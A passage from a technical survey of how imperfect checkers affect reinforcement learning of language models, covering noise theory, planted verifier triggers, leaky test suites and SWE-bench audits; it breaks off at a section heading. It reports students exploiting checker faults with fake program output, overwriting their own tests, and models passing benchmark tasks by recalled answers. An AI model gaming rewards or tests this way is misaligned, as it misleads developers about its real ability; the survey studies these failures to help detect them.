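With the checker that accepted near misses, the student plateaued for a different reason. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer passed, so all four attempts at a sum earned the same reward and the student could learn nothing more from comparing them.

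### Why random errors mostly slow learning down

The delays under random errors follow from a short calculation. Let $s$ be the student's true success rate on a task. The checker accepts a share $a$ of right attempts (its true-positive rate) and a share $b$ of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). The student's average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = a s + b(1-s) = b + (a-b)\,s = b + J s, \qquad J = a - b.$$

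The student receives $b$ however well it performs, so only the second term rewards it for improving. $J$ is 1 for an exact checker, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong attempts equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong attempts more often than right ones.

GRPO and similar algorithms, which are the usual choice for RLVR, score each attempt by subtracting the average reward for all attempts at that task from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards, $\sigma$. On average, right attempts then score $J/\sigma$ more than wrong ones. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right attempts and 30% of wrong ones, so $J = 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$, and the student is right half the time. The student's average reward is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, which makes $\sigma$ about 0.49 and the difference in score about 1.22. This is about 61% of the difference with an exact checker,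 which would be 2.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a prediction about the whole course of training. In their simplest model, with $\eta$ for the learning rate, the student's success rate changes as

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,s^2(1-s)^2.$$

If $J$ is above zero, $s$ rises towards 1. If $J$ is below zero, $s$ falls towards 0, and if $J$ is zero, training pushes it in neither direction. A noisy checker with a positive $J$ therefore slows learning but does not change the value $s$ approaches. At $J = 0.5$, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. If $s$ is 0, it stays at 0 for any $J$.

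Rad and colleagues tested this by reversing verdicts at random while a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve Python problems. The model started at 12.8%. It reached 20.8% with exact verdicts, 18.6% at $J = 0.7$ and 13.4% at $J = 0$, but fell to 0.16% at $J = -0.1$. These results support a change of direction at zero more strongly than the claim that students trained on noisy verdicts eventually catch up, because those students were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

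False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. With $J = 0.3$, the student reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. The formula may explain this. For a student that is right 12.8% of the time, a checker that accepts 30% of right attempts and no wrong ones gives few rewards, so $\sigma$ is small and $J/\sigma$ is 1.56. For a checker that accepts every right attempt and 70% of wrong ones, $J/\sigma$ is only 0.68. Once the student is right more than half the time, the second checker has the higher $J/\sigma$, so false positives may not be more harmful for a strong student.

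### When errors affect a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that it also matters whether random errors affect single attempts or all the attempts at a task together. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, with 16 attempts at each. The reward was the share of a problem's three tests that the program passed.

If the checker reverses its verdicts on the whole group, every attempt's score changes sign. Write $A$ for the scores under exact checking and $p$ for the probability of a reversal. The expected scores are then

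$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

They point in the original direction as long as $p$ is below one half. Reversing individual attempts instead changes which attempts in the group rank above the others.

The student's best score was 0.900 with no errors. With 10% noise, it was 0.891 when the errors hit whole groups, 0.864 when they hit single attempts and 0.854 when they hit individual test results. Averaged over two late evaluations, students trained with whole-group errors trailed those trained without errors by 0.6 points at 20% noise, 2.0 points at 30% and 8.4 points at 40%. Plesner and colleagues warn that the true losses could be larger, because they tested on only 90 problems and ran each setting only a few times.

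The formula for $J/\sigma$ suggests that the extra damage from single-attempt errors falls mainly on hard tasks. Suppose one attempt in 16 is right and 10% of verdicts are wrong. Whole-group errors leave the right attempt with 80% of its normal lead. Single-attempt errors leave it with about 54%, because they also reward some of the 15 wrong attempts, which raises $\sigma$. When half the attempts are right, both kinds of error leave 80% of the lead. A student trying to overtake its teacher needs to learn from tasks where success is rare, so even random errors may harm it more than an average over all tasks would suggest.

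Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with grader models, whose errors are unlikely to be random. The student scored 0.487 before training. Its best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader. With the smaller grader, the student peaked early and then fell to 0.652, while the grader's scores for it kept rising. The student may have found something that the grader wrongly accepts. But they ran each grader only once, and the two graders differ in more than accuracy, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

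### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

The theory of random errors can't explain the collapse under "python". That checker accepted every right answer, so its $J$ could never fall below zero, and according to the formula the student should never have got worse. But the formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, whereas this checker passed every wrong answer containing the word "python" and rejected all the others.

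Each student learned a way of working that went with its word, rather than just adding the word to its usual answers. The "Certainly" student opened with "Certainly!" and then did the sum step by step, mostly correctly. The "python" student wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. For the sum at the start of this section, it gave −33.054; the correct answer is 79.637.

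Egashira and colleagues measure how well such a habit fits the task by its conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the attempts that contain the trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ the score that attempt $y$ would get from an exact checker, compared with the other attempts at the same sum. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

$C(t)$ is positive if attempts with the trigger tend to be better than the rest, and negative if they tend to be worse. The initial trigger frequency is the share of attempts that contain the trigger before training. To see how it interacts with $C(t)$, Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as its trigger. They describe four in detail.

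| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that went with good arithmetic led to a plateau even when they were rare at first, because the student picked them up as it learned to add. For phrases that went with bad arithmetic, the outcome depended on how common they were at the start. "Let me verify" was so rare that it disappeared before the student had much chance to benefit from it. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the student trained with that trigger kept repeating the instructions without answering.

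The same checker fault can ruin one student's training without affecting another's. When Egashira and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, it never wrote "python", which would have triggered the fault, and it learned as if the checker were exact. A student that gets its habits from a teacher may pick up such a trigger through distillation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) in which students could overwrite their own tests. Six students first learned from recorded solutions, 1.2% of which cheated in this way. Two of the six started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight students without that preparation, two also learned to cheat, but their performance only levelled off. There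 were too few students to tell whether distillation makes cheating more common, but the results suggest that it can make the damage to performance worse.

Triggers that worked only part of the time did less damage. When "python" got a wrong answer accepted 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but the students no longer collapsed completely. Qwen began to collapse and recovered after about step 100, but it ended below its normal level. When the trigger worked 50% of the time, the students did not exploit it and learned almost normally.

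Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but that can't explain it, because conditional advantage depends on whether the answers are really correct, not on how often the trigger works. More likely, the result depends on whether the trick earns more reward than honest arithmetic. A fake program that passes 80% of the time earns more than arithmetic that is right 20% of the time, but less than arithmetic that is right 86% of the time. A trick that always works earns at least as much as any level of skill. This explanation fits Qwen's recovery, but not why the students ignored the 50% trick early on, when it still earned more than their arithmetic.

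A checker's overall error rate before training therefore does not reliably predict how much it will harm the students. In another comparison, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the true value or only those below it. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet the students did worse, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

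### Finding out that something is wrong

An exact checker that takes too many resources to run at every step can still help if it is used occasionally. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, the students' progress was delayed instead of plateauing, but preventing the collapse under "python" required the exact checker at every second step. Even then, the students usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Because the faulty checker then accepted everything, they learned only from the exact steps.

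*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains why some outside information is necessary. Suppose that over some stretch of training the share of attempts that pass rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of passing attempts that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The rewards rise, but the true success rate falls from 54% to 48%. Moya and colleagues also prove that accepted errors can reinforce themselves. As they make up more of the rewarded attempts, they carry more weight in the next update, which favours their further growth unless learning to be correct has a strong enough opposing effect.

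They also prove that the complete training record is not guaranteed to reveal accepted errors. The record consists of the tasks, attempts and verdicts, and anything a developer can calculate from them. It would have been the same if every accepted attempt had been correct, so no adjustment based on the record alone is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers.

This result is about guarantees. A person who read the invented program outputs would soon see the problem, but they would be using knowledge of arithmetic that the checker lacks, and so acting as a second checker. Moya and colleagues base a correction on this idea, auditing some of the accepted attempts to find out whether they are really correct. In an experiment with a language model, correct answers had declined as rewards rose, and the correction reversed that decline.

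A developer can also look for a checker's blind spots before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes running the checker and a stricter one on many generated attempts and looking for those that only the first accepts. This can expose a fault with little effort, but finding no such attempts doesn't rule one out, because a student makes many more attempts during training and could still find it.

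### How imperfect checkers can be both harmless and destructive

Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier good enough, while Zhu and Kang (2026) titled their paper *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Gupta and Joshi argue that the two papers describe different kinds of error. They class the errors in Plesner and colleagues' paper as harmless, along with those in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025). In that study, a Qwen model learned mathematics while the checker reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions. The model's score on a standard test rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct verdicts. $J$ was 0.2, so the theory predicts that the model would learn. When the checker reversed its verdicts on 50% of the questions, $J$ was zero and the model failed to learn.

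Zhu and Kang instead put wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes into the answer key. Scores fell by 1.5 points on average when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. When a question's key is wrong in this way, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts a mistake the model already tends to make. $J$ is then negative for that question, even if it is well above zero for the whole collection. A teacher's mistakes in an answer key are likely to be of this kind, since a student that learned from the teacher may well share them.

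Random errors aren't always harmless either. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* by El Mansouri and colleagues (2026). Training in that paper included a common penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty the student settles at an intermediate level that depends on $J$, so longer training may not make up the loss. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of verdicts were wrong, which the theory does not predict.

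Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the student can find an error and reproduce it. The best support comes from planted errors, like those of Egashira and colleagues, but some comes from errors that occurred naturally. One grader model they describe tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning. After a student trained against it, 94% of the student's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Natural errors in program test suites have sometimes proved much harder to exploit. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

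### Checkers that weaken as the student improves

All the calculations above assume that the checker's accuracy stays the same while the student learns, but a grader model can become less accurate simply because the work it grades gets better. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and then grade one another's solutions without an answer key. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen grader rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

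Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model more often misses a case early and then reasons consistently from there, so its wrong solution reads like a correct one. If the grader accepts 95% of correct solutions from both models, its $J$ is 0.63 for the weaker model and 0.12 for the stronger. A larger grader would not have helped much, because the advantage of strong graders over weak ones shrank as the models producing the solutions got stronger.

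On hard problems, graders make the opposite error and reject correct solutions, because they often compare a solution with one of their own. According to Gupta and Joshi, graders in Zhou and colleagues' data wrongly rejected 49% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

These figures compare finished models, none of which was learning from the grader's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat the weakening as a hypothesis for checkers that have an answer key or tests. For some other rewards, they cite evidence from training. In one run, the student was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer, and accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another case, a weak grader scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the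 answers did not really meet grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger grader showed no such trend.

When a teacher grades its student, both kinds of error are likely to become more common as the student nears the teacher's level. If the teacher accepted 83% of wrong solutions and only 51% of right ones on the tasks it usually fails, as in the worst figures above, $J$ would be −0.32 and training would make the student worse at those tasks. A grader that had helped the student early in training would then harm it near the end. However, the two figures come from different comparisons and may never occur together.

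Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the student's own attempts at both the start and the end of training.

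## Small programs with few tests

The tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two popular collections of short Python tasks, have unintentional errors. Each task has only a few tests, and some wrong programs pass them. One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also cut off the decimals, turning 2.5 into 2, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. A later project, EvalPlus, generated many more tests for both collections and released the expanded versions as HumanEval+ and MBPP+. An MBPP task has about 3 original tests, and MBPP+ adds about 105.

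Researchers can have a model work against a weak set of tests, then use a stronger set for the same tasks to measure how often its programs are correct. They have done this with models that retried until they passed and with students that trained on the weak tests' results.

### Retrying until the tests pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked whether a weak model can match a strong one by writing programs until one of them passes. Their answer rests on a short argument:

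1. The weak model hands in the first program that passes, and has no other information about whether it is right.
2. Each try is a fresh draw from the same model. More tries make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't change what share of the passing programs is right.
3. On any one task, the weak model's accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of its passing programs that are right.
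4. If the strong model's average accuracy in a single try is higher than the average of those shares, no number of retries closes the gap.

In symbols, the weak model can never catch up if

$$\Pr_{\text{strong}}(\text{right}) \;>\; \Pr_{\text{weak}}(\text{right} \mid \text{passes}).$$

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact success rate on a task after $N$ tries. As before, $s$ is the model's success rate in one try, and the tests accept a share $a$ of right programs and a share $b$ of wrong ones. A share $m = as + b(1-s)$ of the model's programs then passes, and

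$$\Pr(\text{right after } N \text{ tries}) = \frac{as}{m}\,\big(1-(1-m)^N\big).$$

The second factor is the probability that at least one program passes. It approaches 1 as $N$ grows, so the product approaches $as/m$, the share of passing programs that are correct.

Suppose one task is easy and another is hard, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. The success rates in this table are invented.

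| Task | Weak model, one try | Weak model's programs that pass | Weak model, unlimited tries | Strong model, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 85% | 94% | 95% |
| Hard | 5% | 29% | 17% | 40% |
| Average | 42.5% | 57% | 56% | 67.5% |

Retrying helps the weak model, but almost all of the gain comes within the first ten tries, and the model stays more than 11 points behind. On the hard task, most of the programs that pass the tests are wrong, so the model usually submits a wrong one. With a perfect checker, it would solve the same task 99% of the time given a hundred tries.

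Most of the weak model's passing programs solve the easy task, and more solutions to that task don't help with the hard one. Pooling the two tasks therefore gives a misleading ceiling. Of all the passing programs, 75% are right, which makes the strong model's 67.5% seem within reach.

In the experiment, models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the extended tests. Many of the weaker models had a ceiling below the single-try accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. Incorrect programs passed most often on tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

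These models are out of date, but the inequality applies to any pair of models and any checker with false positives. It stops applying when the weak model gets new information, for example by revising its program after reading an error message, writing further tests, or comparing its passing programs and submitting one that agrees with most of the others. The inequality also favors the weak model by allowing it unlimited tries and the strong model only one. A weak model whose ceiling is above the strong model's accuracy can eventually match it, but this doesn't count as overtaking because the two models don't have equal budgets.

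Each retry is also riskier than the one before. Stroebl and colleagues modelled Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval by treating the benchmark as a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Llama's programs are correct 87% of the time on the easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on the hard ones. The tests accept a quarter of its wrong programs. With these figures, the first try produces a correct program 56% of the time and an accepted wrong one 11% of the time. The tasks that remain after a rejection are mostly hard, so a third try produces a correct program only 15% of the time and an accepted wrong one 21% of the time. If a hidden bug does as much harm as a correct program does good, it is better to stop after two tries.

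### Wrong programs from strong models

One error rate, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, moves in the opposite direction and is higher for stronger models. Iyengar found this by reanalysing the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

This is consistent with the earlier finding, because the probability that a wrong program passes is different from the probability that a passing program is wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85% of the time, and the tests accept every right program. If each model writes 1,000 programs, the weak model passes with 100 right programs and about 14 of its 900 wrong ones. The strong model passes with 850 right programs and about 47 of its 150 wrong ones. So about 12% of the weak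 model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's.

The rate that rises with ability matters more for training because its rise reduces $J$, the gap between the shares of right and wrong attempts that the checker accepts. Graders likewise became less reliable on the work of stronger models. If a checker gives scores, adjusting the passing score can sometimes fix the problem. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong mathematics answers from a large and a small Llama model. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. After Iyengar adjusted the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, 9 did, about what chance would give. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no score to adjust, so a developer would have to write better tests.

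### Why the highest scores matter most

A checker that gives scores can also be made stricter by raising the passing score. This lowers both $a$ and $b$, but usually not in the same proportion, so it changes the highest accuracy that retrying can reach. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the accuracy a model can eventually reach on a task depends on how $a$ compares with $b$ when the checker is so strict that it accepts almost no wrong answers.

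Let $a(b)$ be the share of right answers that the checker accepts when its passing score lets through a share $b$ of the wrong ones. This is the checker's ROC curve, a standard way to plot the trade-off between the two kinds of error. If the curve starts at zero with slope $k = a'(0)$, the model's accuracy approaches

$$\frac{k s}{k s + (1-s)}$$

as the passing score rises and the number of tries grows. Retrying therefore multiplies the odds of being right by $k$, at most. For a model that is right 5% of the time, a slope of 4 gives a ceiling of 17%, and a slope of 100 gives 84%. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the ceiling is 100%.

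The hard task in the table is the case with slope 4. Every correct program passes its tests, and so do a quarter of the wrong ones. Passing all the tests gives the highest possible score, so being more selective would mean rejecting some of the passing programs at random, which takes more tries without improving accuracy.

A checker's average accuracy is a poor guide to this limit, and so are results from a few attempts. Dorner and colleagues prove that a model's accuracy over a few attempts is generally compatible with almost any eventual accuracy. In one of their experiments, a small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, and two models, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, graded the answers. The two graders seemed equally useful when the small model made only a few attempts, but a gap appeared as it made more.

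Measuring the checker's errors directly gives better forecasts of accuracy over many attempts than extending the accuracy curve. Iyengar used 32 labelled attempts per task to estimate a simulated checker's error rates, then forecast accuracy for up to 8,192 attempts. The forecasts missed by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 for a curve fitted to the early results. The advantage was smaller with real tests from programming contests, where the forecasts missed by 2.1 points and the fitted curve by 2.8.

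### From retrying to training

Unlike retrying, training is meant to change the model. Stroebl and colleagues hypothesize that false positives could also limit students that train on passing programs.

Dorner and colleagues provide a partial link. They consider reinforcement learning on a single task, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. As the penalty shrinks, the best possible student $\pi_\beta$ approaches the starting model restricted to answers that pass:

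$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} \pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \pi_0\big(y \mid x,\; c(x,y)=1\big).$$

This student reaches the retry ceiling in a single try but does not exceed it. More training with the same checker would make no difference, because all of its answers already pass.

The proof treats every task separately, but a real student uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns on one task changes its answers to others. Many developers also train without the penalty. Any student whose answers all pass then earns the maximum reward, whether those answers are right or wrong, so the reward alone puts no upper or lower limit on the student's true accuracy.

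In the arithmetic experiments, accuracy after training was above the retry ceiling with one checker and below it with another. With the checker that accepted a random half of wrong answers, training raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 20.6% to 82.2%, while retrying could have raised it to 34% at most. With the "python" checker, which accepted every right answer, training made the model's accuracy collapse, though retrying could not have lowered it.

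So the ceiling doesn't apply to training in general. A student can exceed it if the skills it learns from right answers transfer to other tasks better than the mistakes it learns from wrong ones. Better skills also raise the ceiling. If training on other tasks raised the weak model's success rate on the hard task from 5% to 20%, its limit under retrying would rise from 17% to 50% with the same tests.

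### Three tests against a hundred

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether natural errors do more to spread skills or mistakes. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the design and the main criteria before collecting the data. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned by GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. In one arm, it earned a reward for passing the original tests, and in the other, for passing the extra ones. The arms were otherwise identical, with five random seeds each and 400 training steps. Zhang then repeated the experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

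During training, the Qwen students with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than those with the extra tests. But on 292 new tasks they scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss under 1.5 points was acceptable, and the results for all three models met that standard.

The second arm had trained on the same extra tests that scored both arms on the new tasks. Any gaps in those tests would tend to favour that arm, which makes the small difference between the arms more convincing.

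But training improved the Qwen model only slightly in both arms, by less than 3 points on new MBPP tasks and less than 2 on HumanEval. A loss of 1.5 points would have erased most of that improvement, and even a loss of 0.75 points, which the data can't quite rule out, would be about a third of it. The experiment therefore shows only that weak tests did little damage to a student that was learning slowly.

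Some of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones weren't wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs that had earned the Qwen students a reward, and classed 47.6% as truly wrong. The uncertainty range is wide, from 36% to 61%, because many of the programs come from the same few tasks. The share was 45% for DeepSeek and 63% for Llama, whose programs Zhang checked less thoroughly.

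Most of the rest failed because of problems with the extra tests. In one task, the program must return the length of the longest run of capital letters. EvalPlus generated the expected answers with a faulty reference program, so 48 of the 102 extra tests had the wrong answer. For "Aaa", the expected answer was 0 instead of 1. Other tests used inputs that the task doesn't allow, or an empty input for which the task doesn't define an answer. Some programs were correct but too slow.

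These faults mean that the 8.37 points aren't purely a reward for wrong programs. The faults also cast some doubt on the MBPP results of Stroebl and colleagues, who used the same extra tests as ground truth. They excluded 57 tasks with suspicious tests, which would have removed some of the faults but probably not all. The share of programs that Zhang classed as truly wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48% as the rules for excusing a failure became more complete, so a person still had to check the hundred extra tests.

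### Finding leaks before training

Zhang could predict fairly well which tasks would reward wrong programs. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang ran the original tests and the extra tests on them. Of the programs that pass the original tests, the share that fail the extra ones is the task's leakiness. If 10 of the 16 pass the original tests and 4 of those 10 fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.4.

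Leakier tasks tended to have a larger share of false positives among the programs that earned a reward during training. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.80 for Qwen, 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama. Accounting for task difficulty, which might increase both leaks and false positives, hardly changed the Qwen figure. False positives made up 45.9% of the Qwen students' rewarded programs on the 77 training tasks that the audit had flagged, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

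The audit is limited by its need for a better checker than the one used in training. A developer with a hundred cheap extra tests per task could train on them instead. The audit is more useful when the better check is expensive, such as an expert's reading, because auditing 250 tasks requires checking only 4,000 programs, while training requires checking many more. The developer can then repair the worst tests first. In Zhang's data, repairing the worst tests, which covered 18 tasks, would have removed about half of the false positives.

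An audit with sixteen programs per task can also miss a leak. Programs the students wrote during training revealed leaks on 74 tasks where the audit had found none, although these leaks added little to the total.

The audit was much worse at predicting harm. On 47 new tasks with leaky tests, the Qwen students trained on the original tests ended 1.60 points behind those in the other arm, while on 81 tasks without detected leaks the two arms barely differed. This is weak evidence of damage, because most of the gap came from five tasks and the DeepSeek result was in the opposite direction. A developer who knows where a student will earn false rewards therefore can't predict from that alone how much worse the student will become.

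### Why planted errors did more damage

The mild result is compatible with the collapses in the arithmetic experiments, because the two kinds of fault differ in how widely a student can exploit them. A planted trigger worked on every sum, so a student that discovered it on one sum could use it on the rest. A gap in the tests for one MBPP task usually helps only with that task. For example, a program that cuts off decimals passes when no test contains a decimal, but the same shortcut fails on other tasks.

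Zhang's data fit this explanation. For the largest persistent leak, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the students hadn't settled on a single trick. A search for signs of deliberate cheating, such as hard-coded answers, found none. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of Qwen's training and 15.2% in the last. On most persistent leaks, the untrained models already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching many new ones.

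GRPO also did little to favour wrong programs over right ones. A right program and a wrong one earn the same reward if both pass, so GRPO favours neither. It pushes a student towards a mistake mainly when every passing program in a group is wrong. Among groups with at least one passing program, this happened in about 12% for Qwen and about 14% for the other two models.

Zhang also points out that the original tests have a positive $J$, but the "python" checker had one too, so that can't be the whole explanation. The more important difference is probably whether the same mistake is rewarded on many tasks.

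Another possible explanation is that Zhang's students learned less. With an exact checker, the arithmetic students improved by 65 points or more. A student that gains only 2 or 3 points hasn't picked up many good habits, and may have changed too little to pick up many bad ones.

### What small students leave open

Zhang reran the DeepSeek and Llama experiments on the same 250 tasks with longer training (800 steps, three seeds each), and the share of false positives didn't grow. The DeepSeek result is fairly reliable, but the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

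Results could differ for larger students and longer programs. A long program has more places for an untested fault, so a general habit such as ignoring empty inputs may be rewarded on many tasks. Iyengar found that a stronger student's wrong programs are also more likely to pass. None of Zhang's students had a teacher, so the experiment can't show whether weak tests would stop a student from overtaking its teacher. Like the SERA students, Zhang's students may have been at a stage where strict checking matters little.

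A grader that reads the code could fill some of the gaps in the tests, at least for weak students. In an exploratory follow-up, Zhang asked stronger models to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the original tests, without running any of them. On programs by the small DeepSeek and Llama students, GPT-5.6 rated a random correct program above a random wrong one about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so about 89% of the time. Guessing would score 50%.

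The graders did much worse on programs by stronger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, each graded their own programs and each other's, and all four scores were between 59% and 64%. They did no better on each other's programs than on their own, so the low scores seem to be due more to the programs being hard to grade than to any bias toward their own programs. The evidence is thin, with only two models and one benchmark, but it suggests that reading the code may help least with mistakes made by students close to the frontier.

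## Repairs to real software

A repair to a large program has to fix the reported fault and leave everything else working. Most of the evidence on how well AI models do this comes from SWE-bench and its successors, which take their tasks from the history of public software projects. Programmers on those projects have already dealt with each fault report or feature request, usually writing or changing tests in the process. The benchmarks use those tests to score a model's repair, and developers build many RLVR training tasks in the same way.

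### How SWE-bench scores a repair

The model gets the text of the request and the code as it stood before the programmers made their own change, which serves as the reference repair. It can't see the tests that will score its work. When it hands in a change, the benchmark runs two sets of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference repair is in place. They check whether the model fixed the fault.
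- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference repair. They check whether the model broke something else.

With $F$ and $P$ for the two sets, and $V(u,y)$ equal to 1 if test $u$ passes after repair $y$ and 0 if it fails, the verdict is

$$c(x,y)=\prod_{u \in F \cup P} V(u,y).$$

A single failed test therefore makes the whole repair a failure.

In one task, a correct repair can fail because of a function's name. The task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. Python lets programmers note what type of value a variable should hold, as in `a: str = None`, but pyreverse ignored these notes, and a user asked for the diagram to show `a : String`. The programmers who made the change put part of their new code in a function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name. The user's request doesn't include that name. If a model makes pyreverse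 draw exactly the right diagram but gives its function another name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file that imports `get_annotation`, and the model scores the same as one that did nothing.

### OpenAI's two audits

The original SWE-bench had other tasks like this. In 2024 OpenAI asked engineers to review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The `get_annotation` task was among the 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) uses it as an example and reports a later audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. The audit covered the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

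The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks they examined. In 35.5%, the tests required details a correct repair doesn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. For example, one task came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate faults in the same function. The task describes only one of the faults, but its tests cover all three. A further 5.1% had other problems.

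The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the audit sampled hard tasks, and tasks that reject correct repairs look hard. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the 500, which is still a large share when comparing a student with a strong teacher. If the teacher passes 80% of the tasks, and all of those are sound, the student can gain less than 4 points by being a better programmer.

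Training tasks have the same problem. In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a model inspected training tasks and judged whether each request was clear and whether the tests matched it. Bad tasks were much more common among those a student never solved than among those it usually solved. Removing the bad tasks improved the results of reinforcement learning on two benchmarks and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified. A developer who wants a student to overtake its teacher would naturally look for tasks the teacher fails, but many of those may be impossible to pass fairly.

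Models can also pass flawed tasks by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly call for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some reference repairs or task descriptions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

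SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which cover several programming languages and need longer changes. The best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of these tasks as well. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

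If the broken tasks were all impossible, no model could score much above 70%. Some models do, so they must be passing some of the broken tasks, either by guessing or remembering the hidden requirement or because the tests are too lax.

### Tests that accept bad repairs

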